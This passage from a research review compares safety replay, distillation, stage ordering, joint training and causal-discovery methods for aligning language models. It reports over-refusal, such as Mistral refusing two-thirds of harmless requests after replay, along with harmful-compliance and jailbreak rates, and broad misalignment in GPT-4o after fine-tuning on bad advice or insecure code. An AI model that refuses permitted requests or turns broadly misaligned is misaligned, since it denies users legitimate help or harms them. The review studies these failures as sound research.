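Replay means training again on some of the earlier data. After safety training and then capability training, Ung and colleagues added a third stage on part of the safety data. As little as 5% of the safety data, roughly 110 examples for BBQ or ToxiGenQA, nearly restored the lost accuracy. More data or more training steps helped little. Capability usually fell only slightly, though the drop was largest for the yes-or-no questions.

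Ruellan and Benavides-Prado instead mixed 500 safety examples into each task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that looked harmful with a helpful answer. They compared two ways of using the examples. Replay trained the model on the supplied answers. Distillation penalized changes in the scores that the original model gave to each possible next word:

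loss = task loss + β · (replay loss) + α · (squared difference from the original scores)

Setting α or β to zero switches off one part. The table gives averages over three task orders. "Over-refusal" is the share of deceptively harmful-looking but harmless requests that the model refused:

| Training | Mistral: harmful compliance | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: harmful compliance | Llama: over-refusal |
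|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Replay nearly eliminated harmful compliance but made Mistral refuse two-thirds of these harmless requests. Distillation mostly preserved the original model's behavior, which is a poor result for Mistral because it had complied with half of the harmful requests. Distillation also preserved Llama's excessive refusals. Llama's over-refusal rate had little room to rise on this test, but replay raised it from 4.8% to 24.9% on an easier one.

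None of this showed up in the models' scores on code, summaries and science, which were similar under every method. A developer who checked only those scores and harmful compliance would have chosen replay and missed its main drawback. A more balanced set of safety examples, half harmful and half harmless, lowered Mistral's over-refusal by 11 to 15 points but raised harmful compliance by 1 to 6 points.

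With both replay and distillation, task order no longer had much effect on harmful compliance. Across all six orders, the rate stayed between 6.2% and 8.8% in Mistral and between 0.8% and 2.1% in Llama. So a developer who can add safety examples to every stage gains little from searching for the best task order.

### Smaller steps instead of a new order

Kim and colleagues reduced the damage without any safety data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, and then gave it harmful requests. With common settings, 15.96% of its answers were unsafe. With a better-chosen learning rate, batch size and number of steps, 4.62% were unsafe, and the model followed instructions slightly better. On Alpaca, another instruction dataset, the share of unsafe answers fell from 18.46% to 8.08%.

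This fits the formula for sharp minima. Reordering the stages changes which task the model has to retain during later training, while gentler training reduces ‖Δθ‖, the distance the weights move. The result is a serious objection to inferring an order effect from a single set of hyperparameters, because a harsh second stage can make the learning from any first stage look fragile.

But in the headline figures, an answer counts as safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase, and the gains were smaller on harder tests. On requests designed to get around refusals, the tuned settings lowered unsafe answers only from 57.5% to 48.9%. The model also answered fewer harmless requests, down from 80.5% to 74.8%. Keeping a running average of the weights, starting from the original model, lowered unsafe answers on the same harder requests to 37.3%, and the model still answered 80.0% of the harmless ones.

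The training objective can matter too. In *Objective Matters*, jailbreaks succeeded at similar rates under six objectives after short training on mathematics. After longer training, they succeeded most often under SFT and DPO, and least often under ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference term. But the ORPO runs also used unsafe answers as rejected examples, and this safety data may explain part of the lower rate. On three of the four datasets, the differences between the objectives' averages were within the margin of error.

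### Safety training before harmful data

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that early safety training did not make GPT-4o meaningfully more resistant to later harmful training. They fine-tuned two versions of the model, one with normal safety training and one trained to answer every request, on incorrect advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. Both became broadly misaligned to a similar degree.

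RL gave a different result. When they rewarded versions of OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers, those without safety training became substantially more misaligned. They attribute this to RL training a model on its own answers, which makes its initial behaviour matter more than in SFT. Safety training before a capability stage may therefore be more useful if that stage uses RL.

The last training stage also dominated when it improved the model's behavior. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o. Both this result and the finding that harmless data breaks refusals make sense if the model imitates its latest examples, since ordinary helpful answers contain neither malice nor refusals.

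### Using the same data early and late

A developer who trains a model from scratch does not have to choose between safety training before capability training and safety training after it. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) mixed some of the data for a later stage into pre-training. In one experiment, they pre-trained a 135-million-parameter model on web text, trained it on music data, and then fine-tuned it on chemistry data.

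When the music stage ran until performance stopped improving, models with and without early music data were about equally good at music. After the chemistry stage, those with early music data had lost less of this ability, so a test straight after the music stage would have missed the benefit. The pattern held in all four dataset sequences tested and in a model with a billion parameters.

The models that saw music data early in that comparison also saw more of it in total, so Feng and colleagues ran another test that held the total fixed and varied how much of it came during pre-training. Saving all the music data for the music stage gave the best music performance right after that stage, but moving some into pre-training gave the best music performance after the later chemistry training. This is a fairer test of timing than the pre-training studies of safety data, in which models that started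 earlier also saw more safety data.

The paper explains the result with a simplified two-layer network, in which the strength of each feature is a product w₁w₂. The gradient for w₁ is proportional to w₂, and the gradient for w₂ is proportional to w₁, so if both are zero, neither can grow. Without early exposure to music, the network never develops features specific to it, so the music stage has to alter features that music shares with other subjects. Chemistry training later overwrites those features. With early exposure, the network has some features specific to music, which chemistry training doesn't change.

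The experiments included no safety data, and the results for music may not apply to refusal. Chemistry text seldom involves the features specific to music, but later users may train the model directly on harmful requests, which would involve the features specific to refusal.

### When someone else trains the model last

Putting safety last protects it from the developer's own capability training. If a customer fine-tunes the released model, however, the customer's data comes last.

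Guo and colleagues tested whether more safety training just before release would help. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct an extra stage on either 256 or about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, after which it complied with none of the harmful test requests. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions:

| Extra safety examples | Harmful compliance before | After 100 instructions, all weights | After 100 instructions, LoRA | After 5,000 instructions, LoRA |
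|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| About 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

The perfect score before release didn't predict what would survive later training. The small safety stage left the model worse off in all three comparisons, while the large one helped in two. Training all the weights on just 100 instructions also lowered the original model's MMLU score from 69% to 55%. Gentler settings would probably have done less damage, but the developer doesn't choose the customer's settings.

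A small number of safety examples can repair accidental damage. After fine-tuning on 100 instructions, 10 safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0%, and after 5,000 instructions, 50 were enough. A company that fine-tunes its own models for customers could add this repair stage to every job. It should also test whether the repaired model refuses harmless requests that look harmful. Guo and colleagues checked the repair's side effects with knowledge and reading tests, which would not reveal over-refusal like Mistral's.

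If the developer publishes the weights, the repair depends on each user. A careful user can add safety examples, but someone who wants harmful answers can leave them out or train on harmful data directly, and no order of training before release can prevent that.

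## Does the order of the alignment stages themselves matter?

When developers train helpfulness and harmlessness as separate stages, the order can determine which of the two ends up stronger, while their average may barely change. This effect varies greatly in size between datasets, and strong one-way influence between two objectives does not reliably come with a large order effect.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in both orders

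Lin, Xu and colleagues (*OrthAlign*, 2025) used DPO to train a Llama 3 model on 10,000 preference pairs for harmlessness and 10,000 for helpfulness, in both orders. They compared plain DPO with their method, OrthAlign, which confines the second stage to directions in weight space that the first stage barely used. They measured harmlessness as the share of answers to harmful requests that a safety classifier judged safe. They measured helpfulness as the win rate for answers to ordinary requests, as decided by a judge model, with the starting model at 50%.

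| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.73% | 50.00% | 48.37 |
| DPO, harmlessness only | 90.38% | 35.90% | 63.14 |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 38.46% | 77.23% | 57.85 |
| DPO, harmlessness then helpfulness | 56.53% | 72.29% | 64.41 |
| DPO, helpfulness then harmlessness | 75.07% | 62.36% | 68.72 |
| OrthAlign, harmlessness then helpfulness | 88.07% | 71.12% | 79.59 |
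| OrthAlign, helpfulness then harmlessness | 92.69% | 61.87% | 77.27 |

Lin and colleagues conclude from the last two averages that OrthAlign is robust to training order, but in those averages gains in helpfulness offset losses in harmlessness. Moving helpfulness from first to last raises helpfulness by about 9 points and lowers harmlessness by about 5. With plain DPO, the same move raises helpfulness by 10 points and lowers harmlessness by 19. OrthAlign therefore makes harmlessness much less sensitive to order, but helpfulness depends on order almost as much as it does with plain DPO.

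The DPO harmlessness figure of 56.53% for the harmlessness-then-helpfulness run is doubtful, because it is 66.53% in the paper's main two-objective results. With the higher figure, that order would average 69.41, slightly better than the opposite order. There is a trade-off between the objectives either way, but which order has the better average depends on which figure is correct.

The single-objective runs help explain the order effect. Harmlessness training raised the harmlessness score by 43.7 points and lowered the helpfulness score by 14.1. Helpfulness training raised the helpfulness score by 27.2 points and lowered the harmlessness score by 8.3. As a fraction of the gain on the trained objective, the two losses are almost equal, at 0.32 and 0.30.

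If these effects simply added up, both orders would end at 82.1% harmlessness and 63.1% helpfulness. Training harmlessness last came fairly close, at 75.1% and 62.4%. Training helpfulness last ended 26 points below the prediction on harmlessness (16 with the higher figure) and 9 points above it on helpfulness. So most of the order effect comes from helpfulness training undoing earlier harmlessness training, beyond the drop in harmlessness it causes in an untrained model. The spillover matrix doesn't show this, because the two objectives look about equally influential in it.

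### Four pairs of objectives

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, ran a similar comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four pairs of objectives. They did not let the model write answers. Instead, they took held-out pairs of existing answers and counted how often the trained model favoured the better answer by a wider margin than the original model did. The original model scores 50% by definition. Each cell below gives the final accuracy on the first-named objective and then on the second:

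| Objectives (dataset) | Trained in the order named | Trained in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | 61.4%, 57.8% | 59.7%, 55.4% |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 95.9%, 58.7% | 95.4%, 57.4% |
| Verbosity, coherence (HelpSteer2) | 80.1%, 59.8% | 83.9%, 57.0% |
| Instruction following, honesty (UltraFeedback) | 87.8%, 86.0% | 87.9%, 84.1% |

Training an objective later clearly improved its results only for verbosity and coherence. In both harmlessness–helpfulness pairs, training harmlessness first gave slightly better results on both objectives. These gaps are at most 2.4 points and come from one seed, so they are weak evidence for putting harmlessness first, but they also don't support the rule that safety training should come last.

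On HH-RLHF, the effects of helpfulness and harmlessness training are nearly additive. Bhandari and colleagues report that later harmlessness training removed 69% of the average preference margin that the model had gained on helpfulness, a fall of 0.503. Harmlessness training lowered the same margin by 0.508 in a model with no helpfulness training, so ordinary spillover, rather than severe forgetting, accounts for the whole loss. In the opposite order, helpfulness training lowered the harmlessness margin by 0.218, less than the 0.362 it removed from the original model.

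Training strength may explain why Lin and colleagues found so much more erasure. They made three passes through the data at a peak learning rate of 0.0001, while Bhandari and colleagues made one pass at half that rate.

PKU-SafeRLHF is the clearest case of one-way influence without an order effect. Training on helpfulness raised harmlessness accuracy by 23.5 points, while training on harmlessness raised helpfulness accuracy by only 1.4. Yet training in either order gave final accuracies within 1.3 points of each other on both objectives. Harmlessness training alone reached 95.6% harmlessness accuracy, so the gain from training on helpfulness first made little difference to the final harmlessness score.

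These datasets may not teach what their names suggest. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, checked the labels with GPT-4o-mini and found that 82.2% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe, because "preferred" meant only the safer of two answers. In the single-turn part of HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. If an experiment uses such labels without filtering, the two objectives whose order it tests may be rather muddled.

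Siboni and Rostami directly tested whether one-way influence predicts the better training order, though they studied types of task rather than dispositions. They trained small Qwen3 models on two task types in consecutive blocks and measured accuracy on a target type. Both orders used the same examples and seed. They used their transfer map to predict, in advance, that the type that helped the target more should come last, and that the gain from this order would be half the difference between the two types' effects on the target.

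The 99 runs included 30 in each order and 30 with the two types shuffled together. In one pair, training on definitions last improved accuracy on multi-hop questions by 7.75 points over shuffling, for the same amount of training. But Siboni and Rostami conclude that the map does not, in general, predict the effect of order. The idea that a map of dependencies could also serve as a training schedule therefore failed its most direct test so far.

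### Easy examples first, within one objective

Order can also matter inside a single stage. Kumar and colleagues kept the objective fixed, safety, and changed only how DPO moved through the preference pairs. Their method, Staged-Competence, works as follows:

1. Let the model answer each prompt before any safety training. Use text embeddings to compare its answer ŷ with the safe answer y⁺ and the unsafe answer y⁻. The margin is m = cos(ŷ, y⁺) − cos(ŷ, y⁻), and a high margin marks an easy pair.
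2. Sort all the pairs from easy to hard and divide them into three equal groups.
3. Within each group, start with the easiest pairs and gradually widen the pool. At step t of T, the eligible share is c(t) = √((1 − c₀²)t/T + c₀²), where c₀ is the share at the start. If c₀ is small, about half of the group is eligible after a quarter of the steps.
4. After each group, make the current model the new reference for DPO, so that the next group's training measures change from there.

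They tested this on versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B that lacked their built-in refusals, with three seeds each. The last column averages the share of harmful answers over the three models and three sets of harmful requests that differ from the training data:

| Method | Order of the pairs | New reference between groups | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random | No | 23.5% |
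| Sequential | Fixed, easy to hard | No | 19.3% |
| Curri-DPO | Easy group first, random within each group | Yes | 19.1% |
| Sqrt-Competence | Random from a growing pool | No | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | Random from a growing pool within each group | Yes | 9.9% |

Staged-Competence also lowered the average success rate of five jailbreak attacks from 37.4% to 20.9%. Scores on two capability tests changed by at most about 3 points, and the models still answered almost all harmless requests that looked harmful. Harmful answers fell by 24.8 points in Qwen3-8B but by only about 8 points in each of the other two models.

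Sorting alone accounts for about 4 of the 13.6 points. The growing pool contributed more, but part of its benefit may come from repetition rather than order, because easy pairs are eligible for longer and the model sees them more often.

The result is therefore not evidence about whether harmlessness training should come before helpfulness training. Easy and hard examples of the same objective have a natural order, because the easy ones may make the hard ones more effective, but two different objectives needn't have one. A developer can still sort the examples by difficulty within each stage, whichever stage comes first.

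### What developers have chosen

Published training pipelines differ in where they place RL from human feedback (RLHF). In *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee et al., 2025), NVIDIA trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters using SFT, followed by five RL stages in this order: RLHF, instruction following, mathematics, code, and software engineering.

They put RLHF first because it improved both reasoning and the general quality of answers, partly by making the answers less wordy. They also report that later stages rarely lowered the scores reached in earlier ones. In previous work, RL on mathematics had also improved code, and subsequent RL on code had not made mathematics worse. Some of their reasons for separate stages are about engineering. Checking a mathematical answer against a rule is far faster than running code, so a separate mathematics stage doesn't have to wait for slow code tests.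 Each stage can also have its own settings.

After the full RL sequence, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 17.9 points higher than it had after SFT on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, 7.3 points higher on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and 14.4 points higher on a set of recent programming problems. But this compares the sequence with no RL at all, and a different order might have done as well or better. The main benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, code, tool use and following instructions, but not refusal, sycophancy or similar dispositions, so the finding that little was lost may not extend to these dispositions.

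Other developers chose differently:

- **Nemotron-Cascade 2** (March 2026), the successor, began with instruction following and moved RLHF later. Its developers say that no order is universal.
- **ZAYA1-8B**, from the company Zyphra, left RL on behaviour until last.
- **HyperCLOVA X THINK**, from the Korean company NAVER, lost some reasoning ability when RLHF came second, after RL on reasoning. Its developers then interleaved the two.

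The change in order between the two Nemotron models is a good reason not to copy either order. It doesn't show that the second is better, because other things can also change between generations of a model. The HyperCLOVA observation comes closest to evidence of an order effect, because RLHF lowered reasoning scores when it came after reasoning training. But RLHF might have lowered them just as much if it had come first, and later reasoning training might or might not have repaired the loss.

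Developers' reports are still useful because they cover far more training than the controlled experiments, which used a few hundred steps per stage. They also reflect tests that developers ran but never published. But a developer usually keeps the first order that works, and has little reason to pay for a second full run that changes only the order.

### Training the objectives together

The simplest alternative to choosing an order is to mix the data. If L_H and L_S are the DPO losses for helpfulness and safety, joint training minimizes

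L = γL_H + (1 − γ)L_S

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of helpfulness. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, compared several forms of joint training on a Llama 3 model with the same 46.73% harmlessness and 50% helpfulness at the start:

| Joint method | Source of the answers or scores | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
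|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | Mixed preference data | 56.15% | 71.05% |
| MODPO | Adds a margin for the other objective to DPO's loss | 69.42% | 75.03% |
| RSDPO-W | Samples several answers and pairs those with the largest gap in reward | 94.03% | 70.06% |
| MO-ODPO | Scores the model's own answers under varying weights | 95.00% | 69.06% |
| MORA | Combines harmful and harmless requests in one prompt | 96.54% | 79.13% |

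An even mixture of the data can favour one objective as strongly as a bad order does, instead of giving a compromise between the two orders. Plain joint DPO ended at 56.53% and 72.29%, almost exactly where training harmlessness first and helpfulness second had ended. Helpfulness dominated even though neither objective came last. A developer who mixes the data avoids choosing an order but still has to choose γ.

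*MGDA-Decoupled* argues that fixed weights tend to neglect objectives that are harder to optimize. It proposes seeking an update that improves all objectives at once while accounting for how far each has converged. Such an update is easy to find when the gradients mostly agree. When they point in nearly opposite directions, any shared improvement is small, and the developer again has to decide which objective matters more.

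Huang and colleagues blame the prompts, because a plainly harmful request gives the model no way to be both safe and useful. In their tests, over 30% of the answers to such requests got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 answers instead of 16 did not help. This result is partly true by definition, because their judge scored helpfulness without regard to harm, so a firm refusal had to score badly.

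Their method, MORA, rewrites the prompts by using a language model to merge a harmful request with an unrelated harmless one, as when someone asks for help with a recipe and adds a dangerous question. The model being trained writes eight answers to each merged prompt. DPO then trains it to prefer the best safe answer over the worst unsafe one, which teaches it to refuse the harmful part and help with the rest.

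Order still mattered when MORA was applied in separate stages. Harmlessness was above 99% in both orders, but helpfulness was 73.2% in one and 64.4% in the other. This gap of about 9 points is nearly the same as with plain DPO and with OrthAlign. The first author of *OrthAlign* also led the MORA project, and both papers use the same tests, so this isn't independent confirmation. The tests don't include harmless requests that look harmful, so they would miss over-refusal, which may accompany a harmlessness score near 100%.

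### Keeping the second stage out of the way

OrthAlign keeps the stages separate but limits what the second one can change. After the first stage, Lin and colleagues decompose the weight change in each layer:

ΔW = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U are output directions, and the diagonal of Σ shows how strongly the first stage used each of them. Lin and colleagues put k directions that the first stage barely used into a matrix Û and project the second stage's updates onto them with P = ÛÛᵀ. To choose k, they amplify more and more of these directions and measure the reward on safety data. They keep the largest k for which the reward stays above a threshold, by default two-thirds of its original value.

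The choice of k affects the balance between objectives. Harmlessness fell from 93.8% to 81.3% as the space for the second stage grew from 12 to 26 directions. Helpfulness stayed between 63.6% and 65.8% beyond 14 directions, so a small space was enough in this case.

OrthAlign's mathematical guarantee is weaker than it looks. It assumes that the protected directions contain the whole gradient of the safety score and are those in which the score curves most. But the method picks its directions from the weight change, and these may differ. The theorem also limits how much the safety score can rise, which would be useful only if the score were a loss, where lower is better. The case for OrthAlign therefore rests on its results, and the order table shows that it protected harmlessness much better than helpfulness.

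Bhandari and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that making updates orthogonal removes the main cause of the score losses. In plain sequential DPO, the second stage's gradients were already almost perpendicular to those of the first objective, with average cosines between −0.007 and +0.028. If conflicting gradients caused the losses, the cosines should have been clearly negative when scores fell.

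But a small cosine is weak evidence that two objectives don't conflict. Each gradient comes from a small batch of examples, so noise pulls the measured cosine towards zero. Slight opposition between the gradients can also add up over 281 steps. The HH-RLHF results fit this explanation, since harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin by about the same amount whether or not helpfulness training had come first.

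### Combining separately trained models

A developer can also train one model per objective and then combine them, most simply by averaging their weights. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, this gave 60.4% harmlessness and 67.3% helpfulness, only slightly better overall than plain joint DPO. Averaging makes training order irrelevant but weakens what each model learned.

On-policy distillation uses the separate models as teachers. The student writes its own answers, and a teacher scores each word by how likely the teacher would be to produce it. The harmlessness teacher can score answers to harmful requests while the helpfulness teacher scores answers to ordinary ones, in the same batch. Neither objective is trained last, and the student is trained on the kind of text it will produce in use.

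The developer still has to decide which teacher scores an ambiguous request, such as a question about drug doses, and that decision can favour one objective just as the order of stages does. The student also inherits its teachers' faults, as Mistral and Llama did in the distillation experiments of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. A fair test for alignment stages would compare on-policy distillation with both sequential orders, using the same data and amount of training, and would report each objective separately instead of averaging them.

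## Can causal discovery map which dispositions depend on which?

Causal discovery is a family of methods for inferring from data what influences what. In principle it could separate direct links between dispositions from indirect ones, but nobody has yet produced a map of dispositions reliable enough to plan training with. The closest attempts studied questionnaire answers, benchmark scores or task skills.

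### How the PC algorithm finds arrows

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from A to B if A has an effect on B that doesn't pass through any other variable in the graph. Most causal discovery methods assume that the arrows never form a loop.

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, needs only observations, such as the scores of many models on several traits. It works as follows:

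1. Draw a line between every pair of traits.
2. Remove the line between two traits if their scores are independent, or become independent when the analysis holds one or more neighbouring traits fixed. Record which traits it held fixed.
3. Find cases where A and C each share a line with B but not with each other. If B was not among the traits held fixed to make A and C independent, draw A → B ← C.
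4. Give a direction to any remaining line whose opposite direction would create a loop or contradict step 3.

Suppose warmth has a correlation of 0.6 with sycophancy and 0.3 with factual errors, and sycophancy has a correlation of 0.5 with errors. With sycophancy held fixed, the correlation between warmth and errors is proportional to 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0, so the algorithm removes the line between them. Warmth may raise sycophancy, which raises errors. Errors may instead raise sycophancy, which raises warmth, or sycophancy may raise both warmth and errors. All three graphs produce the same correlations, so the algorithm can't determine the direction of the two remaining lines, however many models the dataset contains.

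*Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (Guo and Dong, 2025) describes this as a general limit. If the relationships are linear and the noise is Gaussian with unequal or unknown variances, observational data can only narrow the possible graphs to a set of equivalent ones.

Step 3 finds a direction only in the opposite case, where warmth and errors are unrelated until the analysis holds sycophancy fixed. Among equally sycophantic models, the colder ones must then have some other reason for being sycophantic, such as not knowing the answer. This test needs a third trait, so with only two, the PC algorithm can't determine whether sycophancy depends on warmth more than warmth depends on sycophancy.

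### What training runs add

An intervention can settle the direction of influence. If training for warmth raises sycophancy but training for sycophancy leaves warmth unchanged, only the first of the three graphs fits. Each row of a spillover matrix is the result of one such intervention.

However, the matrix contains total effects, which combine one trait's direct influence on another with any influence through other traits. Geneticists have the same problem when they suppress one gene and measure the activity of thousands of others. *Large Language Models for Zero-shot Inference of Causal Structures in Biology* (2025) explains that such experiments identify a variable's causal ancestors, which need not be its direct causes.

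If the effects are linear, some matrix algebra can separate the two. Let the rows of a matrix W be causes and its columns effects, as in the spillover matrix, so that w_AB is the direct effect of A on B. Suppose that each point of A adds 0.8 to B, each point of B adds 0.5 to C, and A has no direct effect on C:

| Cause | Direct effect on B | Direct effect on C | Total effect on B | Total effect on C |
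|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | – | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |

The total effect of A on C is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In general, W² contains the effects along two-step paths, W³ those along three-step paths, and so on. The matrix of total effects is therefore

T = W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. An experimenter measures T and solves for the direct effects:

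W = I − (I + T)⁻¹

In this example, the direct effect of A on C is T_AC − T_AB · T_BC = 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, so the graph has no arrow from A to C. Swapping rows and columns reverses every arrow, so the convention has to be fixed first. Guo and Dong define w_ij one way in their main equation and the other way in their example.

Each entry of T must also be the effect per point of change in the trained trait. For dispositions, this means subtracting drift from the spillover and dividing the result by the on-target effect. *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* (Han, Vo and Brown, 2025) scales gene effects in a similar way before estimating the direct effects.

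They also distinguish two kinds of intervention. A hard intervention sets a variable and cuts off its usual causes, while a soft one shifts the variable and leaves its causes in place. Training is usually closer to a soft intervention, because a model trained to be warmer can still become colder when another trait changes. The method requires that training for A affect the other traits only through A. Han and colleagues can reasonably assume that gene editing has few effects on unintended genes. The assumption is much less reasonable for SFT, because its sample answers never isolate one trait.

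### A false arrow from a hidden persona

Suppose that A, B and C are related as before, but training for A also brings out a persona that the experimenter does not measure. The persona contributes to the rise in A. For each point by which A rises, it also adds 0.2 directly to B and 0.2 directly to C. Training for B does not bring it out. The experimenter now measures:

- A's effect on B: 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0
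- A's effect on C: 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.2 = 0.7
- B's effect on C: 0.5

The calculated direct effect of A on C is 0.7 − 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the graph includes a false arrow from A to C. Its arrow from A to B is also too strong. If training for B also brought out the persona, B would appear to influence A as well.

Observational data are just as vulnerable. Suppose the three traits don't influence one another, but the persona gives each pair a correlation of 0.5. Holding B fixed reduces the correlation between A and C only to (0.5 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.33, and the same is true of the other two pairs, so the PC algorithm keeps all three lines.

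In gene research, *Proxy-Adjusted Causal Discovery from Targeted Interventions* (2026) warns that a hidden common cause can suggest a direct link where none exists, even in data from targeted interventions. *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026), also from gene research, proves that some kinds of intervention can still identify the causal graph, but the proof assumes unlimited data and interventions that each change a single mechanism.

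Language models have plausible hidden causes too. Hunter and colleagues found three factors that explain about half of the variation in 19 traits, and these are obvious candidates. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tried to steer five traits of an AI agent and concluded that there was one "agency axis" rather than five separate traits.

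### Feedback or a common cause?

Two traits may also influence each other, which rules out the PC algorithm but not the matrix method. If A's direct effect on B is a and B's direct effect on A is b, the loop amplifies the on-target and off-target effects of each intervention equally. Dividing the off-target effect by the on-target effect therefore still gives a for an intervention on A and b for an intervention on B.

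The "dark triad" experiment by Lulla and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. The ratio from Machiavellianism to psychopathy was 1.70 / 1.49 = 1.14, and the reverse ratio was 1.23 / 1.42 = 0.87. If both ratios were direct effects, a one-point rise in Machiavellianism would raise psychopathy, which would raise Machiavellianism by another 0.99 points, then 0.98, and so on, until a small initial rise became very large. It is much more plausible that both kinds of training brought out the same generally unpleasant character. Researchers should therefore suspect a common cause when the product of the two ratios is close to 1.

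Real feedback between dispositions would also make a causal graph less useful for deciding training order. *Inferring Regulatory Networks by Combining Perturbation Screens and Steady State Gene Expression* (2013) points out that a single causal ordering is not sufficient when the measured influences contain loops. If warmth and sycophancy each raise the other, neither is upstream, so a rule such as "train the upstream trait first" can't be applied to them.

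### A causal graph of values

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, applied the PC algorithm to values, which are close to dispositions. They asked Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT questions about 17 values, such as empathy, achievement and social cynicism. They scored each answer +1, 0 or −1 depending on whether it agreed with the value, then averaged the scores for each value.

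To vary the answers, they used 100 invented roles, each with a name, gender, job and personality type, plus an empty role. They also steered the models with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into more interpretable features. They took the 25 features that were most active on the words "your values" and amplified each a hundredfold. Combining the 101 roles with the 25 features gave 2,525 sets of scores for the PC algorithm.

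They tested the graphs on 25 new roles and on different questions. If a value changed, the values downstream of it in the graph should also change, and the others should not. For comparison, they had GPT-4o draw a reference graph from a psychological theory of human values. The table shows how often the values changed:

| Model and steering | Downstream in learned graph | Not downstream in learned graph | Downstream in reference graph | Not downstream in reference graph |
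|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, roles | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The reference graph was easy to beat, because in all four rows the values it marked as downstream changed less often than the others. Kang and colleagues emphasize that their learned graph beat it, but the gap between downstream and other values within the learned graph is more informative. That gap was 28 points for features in Llama, but only 6 to 13 points in the other rows.

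Even the 28-point gap is not evidence about direction. The test never changes one value in isolation. Kang and colleagues score an arrow from A to B by taking the roles or features under which A changed and calculating how often B changed too. If A changed under 10 roles, B under 20, and both under 8, the arrow from A to B scores 80% and the reverse arrow 40%, but only because B changes more often. A value that changes under almost any steering will therefore look like an effect of the others, as a trait with strong drift does in a spillover matrix. The test also doesn't distinguish a rise in a value from a fall.

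The PC algorithm also assumes that the data include every common cause, but the graph leaves out the roles, which are common causes. On average, a role changed 14.6 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, while an amplified feature changed only 4.3 and 4.2. Some of the arrows probably reflect which values tend to go together in the characters the models played. The graphs are still useful as a rough guide to which values move together, especially for feature steering in Llama, but not for deciding which value to train first.

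### A hierarchy of capabilities

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) looked for causal links between capabilities in public benchmark scores. They used a leaderboard with six benchmarks and over 1,500 models, most of them fine-tuned by other people. A strong base model tends to produce fine-tuned versions that score well across all the benchmarks, so they analysed the versions of each base model separately.

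Within each group, their method splits the variation in scores into statistically independent sources. It then searches for a small, ordered set of hidden capabilities, shared by all the groups, in which each depends only on its own source and on earlier capabilities. Because the method uses differences between the groups and assumes the sources are not Gaussian, it can reveal directions that the PC algorithm would miss.

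The result was a hierarchy of three capabilities in which general reasoning influences instruction following, and both can influence advanced mathematics. The hierarchy fits four base models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen. Jin and colleagues left out a fifth, Qwen2-7B, because the fit was best without it.

They also ran an experiment, which makes this study more informative than most work on leaderboards. If instruction following influences mathematics, then training on instructions should improve mathematics scores. They fine-tuned four base models on roughly 500 examples from IFEval, a test of following instructions:

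| Base model | Instruction following | Advanced mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

The predicted improvement appeared in both Qwen models but not in Llama-3-8B, although Llama's graph contains the same arrow. Jin and colleagues note that their estimate of this influence was larger for Qwen, so a smaller gain in Llama would not be surprising, but no gain at all is hard to count as support. Gemma was not one of the four models used to build the graph. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that better answer formatting may explain part of the improvement in mathematics.

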